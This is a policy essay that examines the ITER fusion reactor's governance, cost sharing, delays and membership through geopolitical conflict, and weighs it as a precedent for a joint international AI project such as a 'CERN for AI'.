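# ITER as a precedent for a joint international AI project

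## What ITER is and how its seven members share the work

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Seven members are building it: the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India. They signed the founding agreement in 2006 and contribute mostly finished reactor parts instead of money. The EU takes part as a single member through Euratom, its atomic energy community. Few other large technical projects include the United States, China and Russia, so writers on AI policy cite ITER as encouragement or warning when they ask whether governments could develop advanced AI together.

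The reactor is a tokamak (a Russian acronym), a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. *The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg 2021) recounts that Soviet physicists had a breakthrough with the design in the late 1960s and that scientists elsewhere then took it up. The fuel is two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. *Fusion Energy* (GAO 2014), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that at about 100 million degrees Celsius their nuclei collide hard enough to fuse into helium and release a large amount of energy. Nuclear Engineering International reports that ITER's target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds at a time. The 50 megawatts cover only the heat that goes into the plasma, and the whole plant will draw more electricity than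 that. ITER is an experiment that will not supply a power grid, and a demonstration power plant would have to come after it.

### From Geneva to Cadarache

Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the project to Ronald Reagan at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. The ITER Organization says he got the idea through Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and a friend from his student days. Cooperation on fusion was the last item in the leaders' joint statement, after topics that included nuclear war and more television coverage of sport, according to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*.

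Fusion suited the occasion because the main nuclear powers had declassified their fusion research in the 1950s and their scientists had exchanged results ever since. As Åberg stresses, useful applications were also so far off that sharing carried little short-term risk. The parties had a financial reason to collaborate too, since each had plans for the next big machine but none thought it could afford one alone. Many researchers still feared that ITER would use up their national budgets.

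Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States began design work in 1988. The planned reactor grew as the designers tried to accommodate every member's wishes, and the United States left in 1998 according to Åberg, or 1999 according to GAO. GAO cites objections in Congress to the project's technical basis, cost and size, while Åberg gives most weight to domestic finances and politics. Åberg adds that the United States had the least at stake in ITER's tokamak design. In the early 1980s, tokamaks made up about 30% of its fusion effort, compared with around 80% in Japan, Western Europe and the Soviet Union.

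The remaining partners then gave up on ignition, the state in which a plasma keeps burning without outside heat, and designed a cheaper machine. ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) put its direct capital cost at 49.2% of the figure for the 1998 design. President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin. China and South Korea joined that year, and India joined in December 2005.

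By the end of 2003 the talks had stalled because the EU wanted to build ITER at Cadarache, in France, and Japan wanted to build it at Rokkasho. Ministers meeting in Moscow chose Cadarache on 28 June 2005, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)240* (2006) lists what Japan got in return. Euratom and Japan would each put €339 million into joint fusion research in Japan. Euratom would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and accept more Japanese staff than Japan's share of the costs would justify. It would also give Japanese suppliers part of its own procurement, equal to about 10% of the construction costs, and their work would count towards Europe's contribution. This is only the European side's account. At least one of the promises had taken effect by the time the agreement was signed, when CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement* named Kaname Ikeda of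 Japan as the nominee for Director-General.

The EU had to strike a similar deal at home. It had chosen Cadarache over a Spanish site, so it gave Barcelona the agency now called Fusion for Energy, which buys Europe's share of the reactor. Bernard Bigot, a later Director-General, told Åberg that this trade-off was perhaps the wrong decision technically but the only way to get the project moving.

### The agreement of 21 November 2006

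The members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris. The agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, has 29 articles and a term of 35 years, which the members can extend by up to ten years. It set up the ITER Organization, the international body in France that designs, assembles and will operate the reactor. A Council with up to four representatives from each member oversees the organization.

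The Council must be unanimous on the most important questions, including the choice of Director-General, the total budget, changes to the cost shares, the admission of new members and proposals to amend the agreement. Any one of the seven members can therefore block a larger budget. On most other matters the members try for consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted to reflect each member's contribution.

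The European Commission gives the voting weights as the negotiators drafted them. During construction, Euratom has three votes and every other member has one, and a decision needs six of the nine votes. Euratom therefore needs three allies to pass a decision, and the other six members can outvote it if they all agree, so no member has a veto. During operation there are 20 votes: six for Euratom, three each for Japan and the United States, and two each for China, India, South Korea and Russia. A decision then needs eleven votes from at least four members, so Euratom, Japan and the United States would have enough votes with twelve but would still need a fourth member. Safety and licensing are an exception, because ITER must obey French nuclear law and decisions in that area require the EU's consent as host.

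The Director-General serves for five years, and the term can be extended once by up to five more. He or she prepares the budget and the project plan, proposes senior staff for the Council to appoint, hires the rest, and is responsible for safety and for the quality of the components. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. The Director-General has management authority only over the Organization's own staff. Each member makes its contributions through a domestic agency, a separate legal body that buys and delivers that member's share of the reactor, and the agreement does not empower the Director-General to give orders to these agencies.

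The negotiators agreed that Euratom, as host, would bear 50% of ITER's construction cost and the six other members 10% each, which adds up to 110%. They therefore divided the estimated cost into elevenths. Euratom pays five (45.45%, usually published as 45.5% or 45.6%) and each of the others pays one (9.09%). The extra 10% became a reserve that the Council could release by unanimous decision and that the members would fund in the same proportions. If the reserve were fully spent, Euratom would have paid half of the original estimate and the others a tenth each. The costs of operation and dismantling are split differently, with 34% for Euratom, 13% each for Japan and the United States, and 10% for each of the remaining four.

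The members share knowledge through licences. Under the annex on intellectual property in the Official Journal of the European Union, a member or company owns what it invents while making its part of ITER. The other members and the ITER Organization get a free and irrevocable licence to use the invention in publicly funded fusion research, and can get a licence for commercial fusion on terms no worse than any outsider gets. The rules are weaker for what a company knew before it took the contract. The ITER Organization may use a supplier's trade secrets to run and repair the reactor, but other members are promised only "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished item. Outside fusion, sharing is voluntary. No member has to transfer technology in breach of its own export controls, and all of them must use what they gain from the project only for peaceful purposes.

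Any member except the EU may give notice that it is leaving once the agreement has been in force for ten years, a point GAO dates to October 2017. Leaving saves a member little money, because it still owes its full contribution to construction and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, its share of the cost of dismantling. The licences it has granted stay valid. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a member and does not provide for a court. Members take disputes to consultation, then to mediation, and to arbitration only if both sides agree.

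### How contributions in kind work

Members make most of their contributions in kind, supplying finished components, systems or buildings instead of cash. These contributions account for more than 80% of construction according to the Commission's memorandum, and about 90% according to the ITER Organization. Åberg calls this share unusually high for a project of ITER's size and traces it to talks in 1989 and 1990. The Europeans had used central tendering to build their previous large tokamak, the Joint European Torus in England, and thought that method more efficient. Other parties wanted less cash to cross borders. They compromised on a small central team for design and integration, with each party organising its own work at home.

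The ITER design report of 2001 divides the reactor into about 85 "procurement packages", each built around one main technology and sized so that it could plausibly be a single industrial contract. Members took packages according to their interests and industrial abilities, and they finished the distribution in early 2006, according to ITER's *The world's largest Erector set* (2014). The United States took twelve hardware items, which the GAO review lists as including the central solenoid (the magnet at the core of the machine), the cooling water system, 75% of the steady-state electrical network and 8% of the conductor for one set of magnets.

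A share like that 8% makes little sense simply as a way to buy parts. The work was divided this way partly because no single supplier could produce enough superconducting strand, but mainly because every member wanted to learn how to make the difficult components, so that its own industry would be ready to build a demonstration power plant afterwards. The designers therefore considered splitting every package between makers, even where that raised the cost. According to the ITER Organization, six of the seven domestic agencies make that conductor and deliver it to winding lines that two domestic agencies have set up.

 

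The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, was also split between two makers. In the 2014 division, Europe had seven of its sectors and South Korea had two. Akko Maas, who manages technical knowledge at ITER, told Åberg that any engineer would advise against this, because the vessel is the first safety barrier and should come from one manufacturer. In 2001, however, ITER's designers had expected that sharing the production of the large magnet coils would add only a small cost, since the schedule called for two sets of tools anyway.

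Each member spends most of its contribution at its own companies, so it ends up with factories and engineers that have made reactor parts. The ITER Organization points out that each member also gets access to all the scientific results and intellectual property the project generates, while paying for a fraction of the work.

Each delivery starts with a Procurement Arrangement, which the ITER Organization and a domestic agency sign. It contains the technical specifications, the management requirements and a value for the contribution. The agency then hires companies to do the work. For some parts, the companies receive complete drawings. For others, they receive only a description of what the part must do and are responsible for the design. The finished part goes to France, where the ITER Organization assembles the reactor. A member meets its 9.1% share when the values of its contributions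 add up to that amount.

Those values are in ITER units of account, a currency used only in the project's accounting. One unit equals $1,000 at January 1989 prices. To value a package, the central design team asked companies in several countries how many hours, materials and tools the job would take. It compared the answers, chose its own quantities, and priced them using world market prices and one standard set of labour rates. The standard wage was 20% above the European level and 20% below the Japanese one, so earning the same credit would cost less in some places than in others. The ITER designers warned that a package's value, converted into a member's currency, should not be expected to match what that member would pay.

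Suppose, using invented figures, that a unit is worth €1,500 and a member owes the project 1,000 units. One of its parts carries a credit of 100 units, so the expected cost is €150,000. Welding problems raise the cost to €300,000, and the member pays the extra €150,000 from its own budget. The part still earns 100 units, so the member still owes 900, and the value of the reactor in the project's books has not changed. If a second member makes an identical part for €120,000, it also earns 100 units and keeps the €30,000 difference.

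This is fair in one respect, since no member pays for another's expensive factories. But a member's spending can rise while its recorded contribution stays the same. Something close to the example happened to the United States before it had signed anything. *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005) gives the US share of the project's $5 billion estimate as $513 million. That figure rose to $792 million once officials had used estimates from American industry and added the cost of a US project office, and to $924 million with a contingency, although the American share of the reactor did not change.

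### Why no exact total exists

*Money talks* (Dulon, 2011) reports a ceiling of 4,700,000 units of account for construction, or €7.3 billion at 2010 rates. Nobody has a total for the money that the seven members have actually spent. A spokesperson for the US Department of Energy explained in Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* (2018) that members price their parts by different methods and do not report those costs to the ITER Organization.

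Outsiders therefore estimate the total cost by scaling up one member's bill, and the result depends on whose bill they choose. The Department of Energy scaled up the high end of the expected American contribution, $6.4 billion, to get $65 billion for the whole project. The ITER Organization stood by $22 billion. Scaling up from the EU's bill gave €25.6 billion, which Bigot thought too high because procurement costs were 15–20% lower in China, India, South Korea and Russia. None of these figures can be treated as the true cost, partly because members allow for overruns differently. The Americans added nearly 50%, while China, Japan and South Korea added nothing.

 

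### Joint AI projects and the "CERN for AI"

A joint AI project would be a programme in which several governments together fund and oversee the building of advanced AI, or large-scale research on its safety. Such a project is often called a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. Some people use the label to mean a shared laboratory with enough compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) for scientists who could not otherwise afford it. Others mean a single international facility that would build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, under joint control. However, CERN's members are nearly all European, and they pay mostly in cash. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are not members of CERN, but both are members of ITER. That makes ITER, the reactor in Provence,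 a natural precedent for an AI project that includes them both.

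## The case that ITER is a warning: cost, delay and divided authority

ITER's critics blame its delays and cost overruns on the seven-member structure that makes it attractive as a precedent. Nobody disputes that ITER is very late and far over its original budget, but it is harder to establish how much of this the structure caused, since scientific projects led by one country can also run late and over budget.

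### Four baselines

A baseline is the agreed scope, schedule and cost that the members measure the project against. ITER has had four, and their cost figures cover different things. The 2001 figure was an estimate for all construction, which the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) gives in 2008 prices. The 2010 baseline had no official total. AFP's *States agree new funding, schedule for nuclear fusion plan* (2010) put the overall cost at around €15 billion, while *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats* (Kramer, 2016) reports roughly €13 billion, scaled up from the EU's bill. The 2016 figure left out the members' in-kind contributions. In 2024 the Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, announced an increase but would not give a new total, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

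| Baseline | Cost figure | What the figure covers | Start of operation | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | €5.9 billion (2008 prices) | All construction, by all members | First plasma in 2016 | About 2021 |
| 2010 | About €15 billion | Unofficial estimate of the overall cost | First plasma in November 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | €4.6 billion extra | The ITER Organization's own costs up to first plasma | First plasma in December 2025 | 2035 (2032 in an earlier draft) |
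| 2024 (proposed) | €5 billion extra | The increase that the Director-General announced | Research operation from 2034 | 2039 |

The EU's bill is a better guide to how far costs have grown, because estimates from different years are available in the same prices. In 2001 the EU's share of construction was estimated at €2.7 billion in 2008 prices. Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) puts it at €16 billion in the same prices. That is about six times as much, although only the later figure includes the agency's running costs.

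The figures are larger in today's money and also cover operation. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put the EU's share at €25.8 billion in 2024 prices, about €4.2 billion more than a year earlier, mainly because of the new baseline. Fusion for Energy raised its estimate again in May 2026, to €27.6 billion in 2025 prices. About €26.5 billion of that is for ITER and the rest for related fusion work. Inflation accounts for part of the rise, but the agency also added about €0.9 billion in 2008 prices for new costs and risks.

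ITER's 2024 plan delayed both full plasma current and deuterium-tritium operation, the reactor's scientific purpose, by four years from the 2016 baseline. The start date moved by nine years, from 2025 to 2034, but the two dates refer to different events. Under the old plan, the reactor would have formed its first plasma in 2025 in a brief test of an unfinished machine, which Barabaschi called "rather symbolic". The ITER Organization would then have added more shielding and the divertor, which carries heat away from the plasma, before the reactor reached full current in 2032. Under the new plan, more of the machine will be in place before it starts in 2034. It will run on deuterium for just over two years, reach full current in 2036, and then shut down for further assembly before deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

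The delay is much longer when measured from the original plan. Charles Seife, who has written a history of fusion, says in Scientific American's *World's Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal* that deuterium-tritium experiments were due about five years after the reactor's start. That would have been around 2021, so they are now running about 18 years late.

Under the new schedule, the project would also outlast its legal basis. The Court of Auditors notes that the project would now end in 2059, while the ITER agreement expires in 2042. Even the ten-year extension that the agreement allows would leave seven years uncovered. A French decree requires the reactor to be operating before April 2037 unless France grants more time.

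### How divided authority raised costs

The members divided the reactor's parts among themselves before the design was finished. Almost ten years after they signed the agreement, the final design was 89% complete and they had built 24% of the components, according to Kramer. Whenever the ITER Organization changed a design, the domestic agency making that part had to pay for the change, because its credit for the part was fixed. The European Commission argues that the ITER Organization was responsible for most of these changes but did not directly bear their cost.

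Europe's worst case was the complex of buildings around the tokamak. A change to a component inside could force a change to the building, and new safety requirements after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident forced further changes. By December 2015, Fusion for Energy estimated the overruns on its in-kind contributions at over €2 billion.

The first plan also had no slack to absorb surprises. Hans-Henrich Altfeld, then head of ITER's project control office, describes the dispute over this in the ITER Organization's *Managing risk in a first-of-a-kind project*. Some members wanted a contingency in the budget and schedule, as is normal for a machine that nobody has built before. Others thought managers would certainly spend it. The members settled on no contingency, which meant assuming that everything would work the first time. The cost-sharing deal included a 10% reserve, but managers could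 not use it unless the Council released it.

The Director-General also had little control over the people making the parts. Robert Iotti, then chair of the ITER Council, called the project "a loose collaboration of competing interests" in a 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?* He said that the Director-General was responsible for everything in theory but could not control the domestic agencies' work, and that any agency could in effect block his decisions. Altfeld, who had spent 23 years at Airbus, said that Airbus can put financial pressure on late suppliers because it has a contract with them, whereas the ITER Organization cannot put such pressure on the domestic agencies.

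The members are also slow to agree. Barabaschi proposed the latest baseline in June 2024, and the Council let the project use it as a working plan without approving its cost. In November 2024 the Council approved a 2025 budget that fitted the proposal, according to the ITER Organization. Fusion for Energy's accounts of May 2026 still list the cost proposal as unapproved, and the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) announced no decision on it in June 2026. The members have thus spent two years building to a plan whose full cost they have not accepted. Because work has continued, this delay has caused uncertainty about funding more than lost time.

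Some of ITER's trouble came from its leaders. The agreement requires the Council to appoint an outside assessor of ITER's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, led the 2013 assessment, which found poor leadership at the top of the ITER Organization. Its recommendations included replacing the Director-General early, simplifying decisions, and strengthening the project culture and awareness of nuclear safety.

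Iotti did not think the model itself was wrong. He thought a project like ITER needs a complete design, strong systems engineering, an experienced organisation, a cost estimate backed by industry, and someone in charge. ITER lacked many of these at the start, and he believed it would have done far better with them. As chair of the Council he had a reason to defend the model, but most of his list is plausible, since the members could have finished the design and asked industry for prices before they signed. But putting someone in charge would have required a different agreement.

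### What the 2015 reforms changed

The Council appointed Bernard Bigot as the new Director-General in March 2015. His plan made the Director-General the chief executive of the whole project, with authority over all technical matters. He set up an Executive Project Board to supervise technical work and created joint teams from the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies for the most important components. He also cut the number of deputies in top management from seven, one for each member, to two. The European Commission saw this as a step towards taking politics out of the organisation.

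The reform that dealt most directly with the overruns was a Reserve Fund, which now pays a domestic agency's extra costs when the ITER Organization changes a component's design. The members finance the fund through their cash contributions, and the Director-General manages it. Because design changes now use up money he controls, he has a reason to avoid them.

An external review in April 2016 found a "substantial improvement in project performance", as Kramer reports. It also found that trust between the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies was "still not deep". The 2016 baseline again had no contingency, so the reviewers warned that its dates and costs were not yet reliable, and the dates did prove unreliable.

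Bigot made all his changes within the existing agreement, so the domestic agencies stayed independent and the total budget still needed unanimous approval. Altfeld compared ITER with Airbus after these reforms, when first plasma was already due in 2025, so even with the Director-General's new authority, the ITER Organization still lacked a contractor's usual means of enforcing a deadline.

The design also kept changing. The 2024 baseline replaces beryllium with tungsten on the wall that faces the plasma, which the Court of Auditors says requires 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with radio waves. Fusion for Energy offered to supply up to 16 of them if it could pay less cash, so a technical change led to a new negotiation over who contributes what. But in its reply to the auditors, quoted in Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, the agency also pointed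 out that tungsten makes it simpler to demonstrate the reactor's safety.

### The vacuum vessel and the cooling pipes

ITER's most visible technical failure came after the reforms. The vacuum vessel consists of nine sectors, each about as tall as a five-storey building. Europe's share fell from seven sectors to five, and South Korea made the other four. At the ITER site, workers combine each sector with two magnet coils and a thermal shield that keeps heat away from the cold magnets. They then lower the module, which weighs about 1,200 tonnes, into the reactor pit. Once all nine modules are there, automated tools are meant to weld the sectors into a ring.

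In November 2021 a helium test revealed a leak in part of a thermal shield delivered in 2020, according to NucNet's *€20 billion project faces delays as defects found* (2022). During manufacturing, bending the cooling pipes and welding them to the shield's panels had stressed the metal, and chlorine residues had been left near the welds. The chlorine slowly reacted with the stressed metal until cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep formed in the pipes. Engineers found cracks in three places, and Barabaschi reasoned that there could be hundreds more. World Nuclear News' *ITER to replace 23km of cooling pipes on thermal shield panels* reports that the project decided to replace all the cooling pipes, about 23 kilometres of them.

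The vessel sectors had a separate defect. When the manufacturers welded together the four segments of each sector, the outer shell warped by more than the specification allowed. The ITER Organization's *Machine assembly* explains that this changed the joints between sectors, so the automated welding tools could no longer reach them and work properly.

Workers had already placed the first module in the pit, in May 2022, when the ITER Organization announced these problems. Engineers considered repairing its joints there, but they had to take the module apart to fix the pipes, so in 2023 they lifted it out and returned it to the assembly hall, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER component removed for repairs*. Welders restored the edges of a sector by adding metal by hand where there was too little, and machines removed it where there was too much. According to the ITER Organization's *Component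 repair*, a consortium of SIMIC and Ansaldo took on this work for two sectors while they hung in the assembly hall. Factories in South Korea and Italy repaired others. Module assembly stopped in September 2022 and did not resume until September 2024.

In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator stopped the ITER Organization from going beyond a certain point in the assembly, because it was not convinced that the planned shielding would protect staff from radiation. More shielding would add weight, perhaps more than the earthquake-resistant foundation could bear. Seife describes a complete stop to assembly, while Physics World describes a brief one. Some work clearly continued, because the first module went into the pit four months later. In March 2023 the regulator also found that someone had falsified the qualifications of certain welders. The ITER Organization banned the welding contractor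 from the site.

The ITER Organization's *Vacuum vessel repair* reports deviations in all nine sectors of the vessel, European and Korean alike, because their manufacturers had used the same welding techniques. The distortion arose within each sector, before anyone tried to join it to its neighbour. A single manufacturer using those techniques could have produced the same faulty joints, so they can't simply be blamed on the decision to order one vessel from two makers.

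The project's disclosure of the delay is easier to criticise. Seife sued under the US Freedom of Information Act and obtained documents showing that ITER had internally forecast a delay of about 17 months in November 2021 and about 35 months in June 2022. ITER's website still gave December 2025 as the start date in early July 2022. Barabaschi later said it had been clear since 2020 that the project could not meet that date. The project has so far kept to its new schedule, and in July 2026 workers installed the sixth module almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

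### Would competition have done better?

Some fusion entrepreneurs think that rivalry would have produced results sooner. In *From moonshots to megawatts* (The Hill, 2025), Oded Gour-Lavie credits the Moon landing to competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, and treats ITER's slow progress as evidence that large multinational projects are inefficient. He blames, among other things, bureaucracy, conflicting national interests, inconsistent funding and long negotiations. He contrasts ITER with private companies such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems in the United States. Gour-Lavie runs a fusion start-up, nT-Tao, so he has a commercial interest in persuading investors and governments that companies will achieve fusion power first.

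The Court of Auditors does not have that interest but shares part of his concern. It lists competition from fusion projects outside the EU among the risks to ITER, because rivals could make ITER's results less relevant by the time they arrive. But Gour-Lavie compares ITER's actual record with companies that have yet to deliver commercial power. Barabaschi, who has an institution to defend, told reporters that he was "very sceptical" of companies' promises to sell fusion power by 2040 (Science|Business, *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, 2024). He thinks that too many other technical problems would remain even if someone had already proved that fusion works.

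None of the original partners thought it could afford the next large machine alone. Without ITER, a race between them might have produced a smaller reactor sooner, or several, or none.

ITER's defenders point out that first-of-a-kind projects overrun even when one country is in charge. The usual example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA led with smaller contributions from Europe and Canada. Planners expected it to take a decade and cost a little over $1 billion, but it took 20 years and cost more than $10 billion. Its cost rose roughly tenfold, while the cost of the EU's share of ITER's construction rose sixfold, although the ITER figures exclude inflation and the telescope figures may not.

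Seife rejects the comparison with the telescope because ITER has taken longer and cost more, and because the telescope was doing its intended work within months of launch, while ITER will need years after it starts before it can run its main experiments. His point about time is a good one. ITER's members planned to switch the reactor on ten years after signing the agreement and now expect to take 28, a proportionally worse delay than the telescope's. On cost, the telescope shows that a project can go far over budget without seven members and seven purchasing agencies, but a single comparison cannot show how much ITER would have saved with one owner.

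The pandemic is a weaker excuse. It slowed manufacturing and shipping, but many large components were already a year or two behind schedule when it began. In February 2017 Bigot told American officials that progress was on schedule, and that a large magnet coil would be ready to ship that month and a vessel sector by the end of the year. The manufacturers finished the coil in January 2020 and the sector in April. Fusion for Energy estimates that inflation linked to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine added €224 million to its costs in 2008 prices, a little over 1% of its total estimate. That figure excludes the cost of lost time. Barabaschi conceded in 2024 that the planning had been "too optimistic" and that managers could have foreseen some of the problems.

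Nuclear licensing is a better defence, because a single country building a reactor of this kind would also have to satisfy a safety regulator. Regulators can also loosen requirements. In June 2026 the ITER Council announced that the French authority had agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from national rules on pressure equipment, which the Council expects to save time and money.

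## The case that ITER shows rival powers can build together

People who find ITER encouraging start from the fact that, despite the delays, it still has all seven members that signed its agreement in 2006. The members have kept building through changes of government, a trade war between the United States and China, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The US Senate tried and failed to pull the country out in 2014 and 2015, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022). Congress reaffirmed American participation in 2020, the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* reports. In June 2026, senior representatives of all seven members met in Provence for the project's 38th Council (ITER, 2026).

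ITER's leaders argue that a shared scientific goal can outlast political quarrels. On a visit to Russia in October 2024, Director-General Pietro Barabaschi compared the project to a marathon, in which a runner may slow down but has to keep going. AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea': chief* (2024) reports that he expected the work to continue despite the difficulties. He and the Russian government both have reasons to praise the arrangement, so the members' actions are better evidence than either's statements.

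### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments cut most of their official scientific ties with Russia. The EU shut it out of Horizon Europe, its main research programme, and Euratom's research programme (Andersen, 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). The White House said in June 2022 that it would wind down research with Russian state institutions. But Ambrose, writing for the American Physical Society, reports that it made an exception for partnerships required by binding international agreements. A spokesperson pointed out that ITER has no provision for expelling a member.

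The EU wrote a similar exception into law. The June 2023 version of its sanctions regulation (European Union, 2023) bars EU, Euratom and national programmes from supporting Russian bodies that are more than half publicly owned or controlled, but exempts cooperation under the ITER agreement. A separate article lets national authorities approve public contracts for civil nuclear research with Russian suppliers.

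These exceptions did not solve the problem of transport. Russia had built one of the reactor's six large ring magnets, a coil about nine metres wide that sits at the top of the machine. It was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, but a ban on Russian ships in European ports delayed it, according to *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project*. In July, Leonardo Biagioni, a finance official at Fusion for Energy, told a conference that sanctions would "most likely" delay the project, but an ITER spokesman told Science|Business that the conflict had had "remarkably little effect". The coil left on 1 November, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022). The European Parliament later listed the war among the causes of slower work in 2022, along with the pandemic and technical design problems. Faulty pipes and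 vessel joints had already stopped module assembly by the time the magnet sailed, so its late arrival probably did little to delay the project.

Russia still supplies parts that the reactor needs, including gyrotrons, panels for the wall that faces the plasma, and the central part of the divertor. *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, the Turkish outlet Harici's summary of a Euronews report, adds switchgear and the resistors that protect the superconducting magnets. It also says that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, set up a factory that can make 30 tonnes of superconductors a year for ITER.

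ITER's relations with Russia have recently become closer. On 4 June 2026 Barabaschi signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, where Soviet physicists assembled the first tokamak in 1954. According to ITER, the agreement covers joint research, sharing scientific information and training young scientists. ITER reports that Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, brought a delegation of 20 to the site the following month and called the project "a unique space of trust". Russia also still has a say over who else may take part. Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) explained that Britain needed the consent of the founding members, including Russia, for the looser form of membership it was considering.

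Some European politicians want Russia's participation in ITER to end. *Russia's involvement in ITER*, a question to the European Commission (Teodorescu Måwe, 2025), called Russia's full membership "deeply problematic" because excluding one party would endanger the whole project. According to the KSE Institute (2025), a Ukrainian research centre, EU energy commissioner Dan Jørgensen confirmed that the EU cannot exclude Russia. He also described Russian influence as "minimised" (Euractiv, relayed by Ground News, 2025). That description is hard to reconcile with Russia's deliveries, its veto over new partners and the agreement of June 2026.

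Lapenko (2026), who works for the Ukrainian non-governmental organisation DiXi Group, makes the fullest objection in *The unpeaceful atom*, arguing that ITER has become a sanctions exception that benefits an aggressor. Russian institutes gain experience with superconductors, magnets and extreme cold, some of which could have military uses, and she says that several of these institutes also work for Russia's defence sector. She names no case in which ITER technology reached a weapon. But the members divided the parts among themselves to train every member's industry, and Russia's industry has learned from the work too.

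Lapenko's counter-example is CERN, which decided in 2022 to end its cooperation with Russia. That was legally much easier than expelling Russia from ITER would be, because Russia was only an observer at CERN, which could let a cooperation agreement expire. ITER's members would have to amend a treaty, and Russia can block any amendment. Lapenko accepts that the two bodies differ legally but thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will. The treaty explains why Russia is still a member, but not why the ITER Organization chose to sign a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute four months after her article appeared.

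### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials sit on the same ITER Council while their countries compete to commercialise fusion. The United States stayed in ITER even after it put a 145% tariff on Chinese goods in April 2025, as Asia Times noted at the time. China makes superconducting cables and magnets for the reactor and helps assemble it. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, told Xinhua in *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026) that China Nuclear Power Engineering is a major partner in the consortium that holds one of the largest assembly contracts. He said its work had exceeded expectations on time and cost. Xinhua is Chinese state media, and Bécoulet has worked with Chinese colleagues since 1991, so he is a sympathetic source. In September 2026 China added a new cooperation agreement with ITER, according to World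 Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026).

Outside ITER, the United States and China are cooperating less on fusion. The Wire China reports that the US Department of Energy discouraged American scientists from attending the International Atomic Energy Agency's fusion conference in Chengdu in October 2025, and that officials warned them that going could jeopardise their government funding. A few years earlier, American scientists had worked on EAST, a tokamak in the Chinese city of Hefei. Scott Hsu, who used to coordinate fusion policy at the department, says EAST was largely based on an American design that nobody had built.

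Both governments now treat fusion as a strategic industry. China's plan for 2026–2030 makes fusion a priority, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences aims to generate electricity from it by around 2030, according to the European Parliament briefing *Nuclear fusion* (Evroux, 2026). That would be about nine years before ITER's deuterium-tritium operation. China's state nuclear company calls fusion "the main racetrack" for future competition among the great powers, according to the Deccan Herald.

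American spending shows the same shift. The US Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $200 million for ITER in the 2025 budget and $170.7 million in 2026. For 2027 the department requested $77.5 million, a cut of 55%, and asked for about $43 million more for other fusion research. In its budget, the White House calls ITER "overbudget" and proposes to spend the savings on domestic fusion technologies. Congress may not agree to the cut, but the request shows that a member can stay in ITER while trying to pay much less towards it.

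National programmes may also make the cooperation easier to sustain. If China and the United States both expect to win the commercial race with their own machines, neither gives up much by helping the other with ITER.

### Assembly in 2026

The reactor itself is the best evidence that the members can build together. In July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, workers lowered the sixth of the nine vessel modules into the pit, an operation that took 30 hours and more than 100 people, according to World Nuclear News. The project expects to install a seventh module by the end of the year and the last in mid-2027.

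South Korea delivered the last of its four vacuum vessel sectors in November 2024. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that Europe's fifth and final sector had reached the site by early October 2026, after 16 years of manufacturing. Marc Lachaise, the director of Fusion for Energy, said the European team had built on what the Koreans learned from making theirs.

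The project is ahead of the schedule it drew up in 2024 but behind the one from 2016. In November 2025 the Council announced that work was somewhat ahead of the 2024 baseline and had cost less than planned, according to ITER (2025). The 2016 baseline had called for first plasma in December 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the fifth of the nine modules went into the pit in May 2026, so the pit held at most four when first plasma was due. The recent pace shows that the members can carry out a realistic plan together, but it does not make up for the years they lost.

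### How AI writers have used ITER

Several proposals for joint AI projects in 2023 and 2024 cited ITER as a precedent, usually alongside CERN, in support of different claims. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) described four kinds of international body that governments might create. One was an AI Safety Project, modelled on large scientific collaborations such as ITER and CERN, which would give leading researchers the compute and model access they need to study how to make advanced AI safe. Ho and colleagues used ITER as an example of how to organise research on that scale, and did not examine how well ITER had worked. They also thought that governments need not run the project, so it did not depend on cooperation between rival states.

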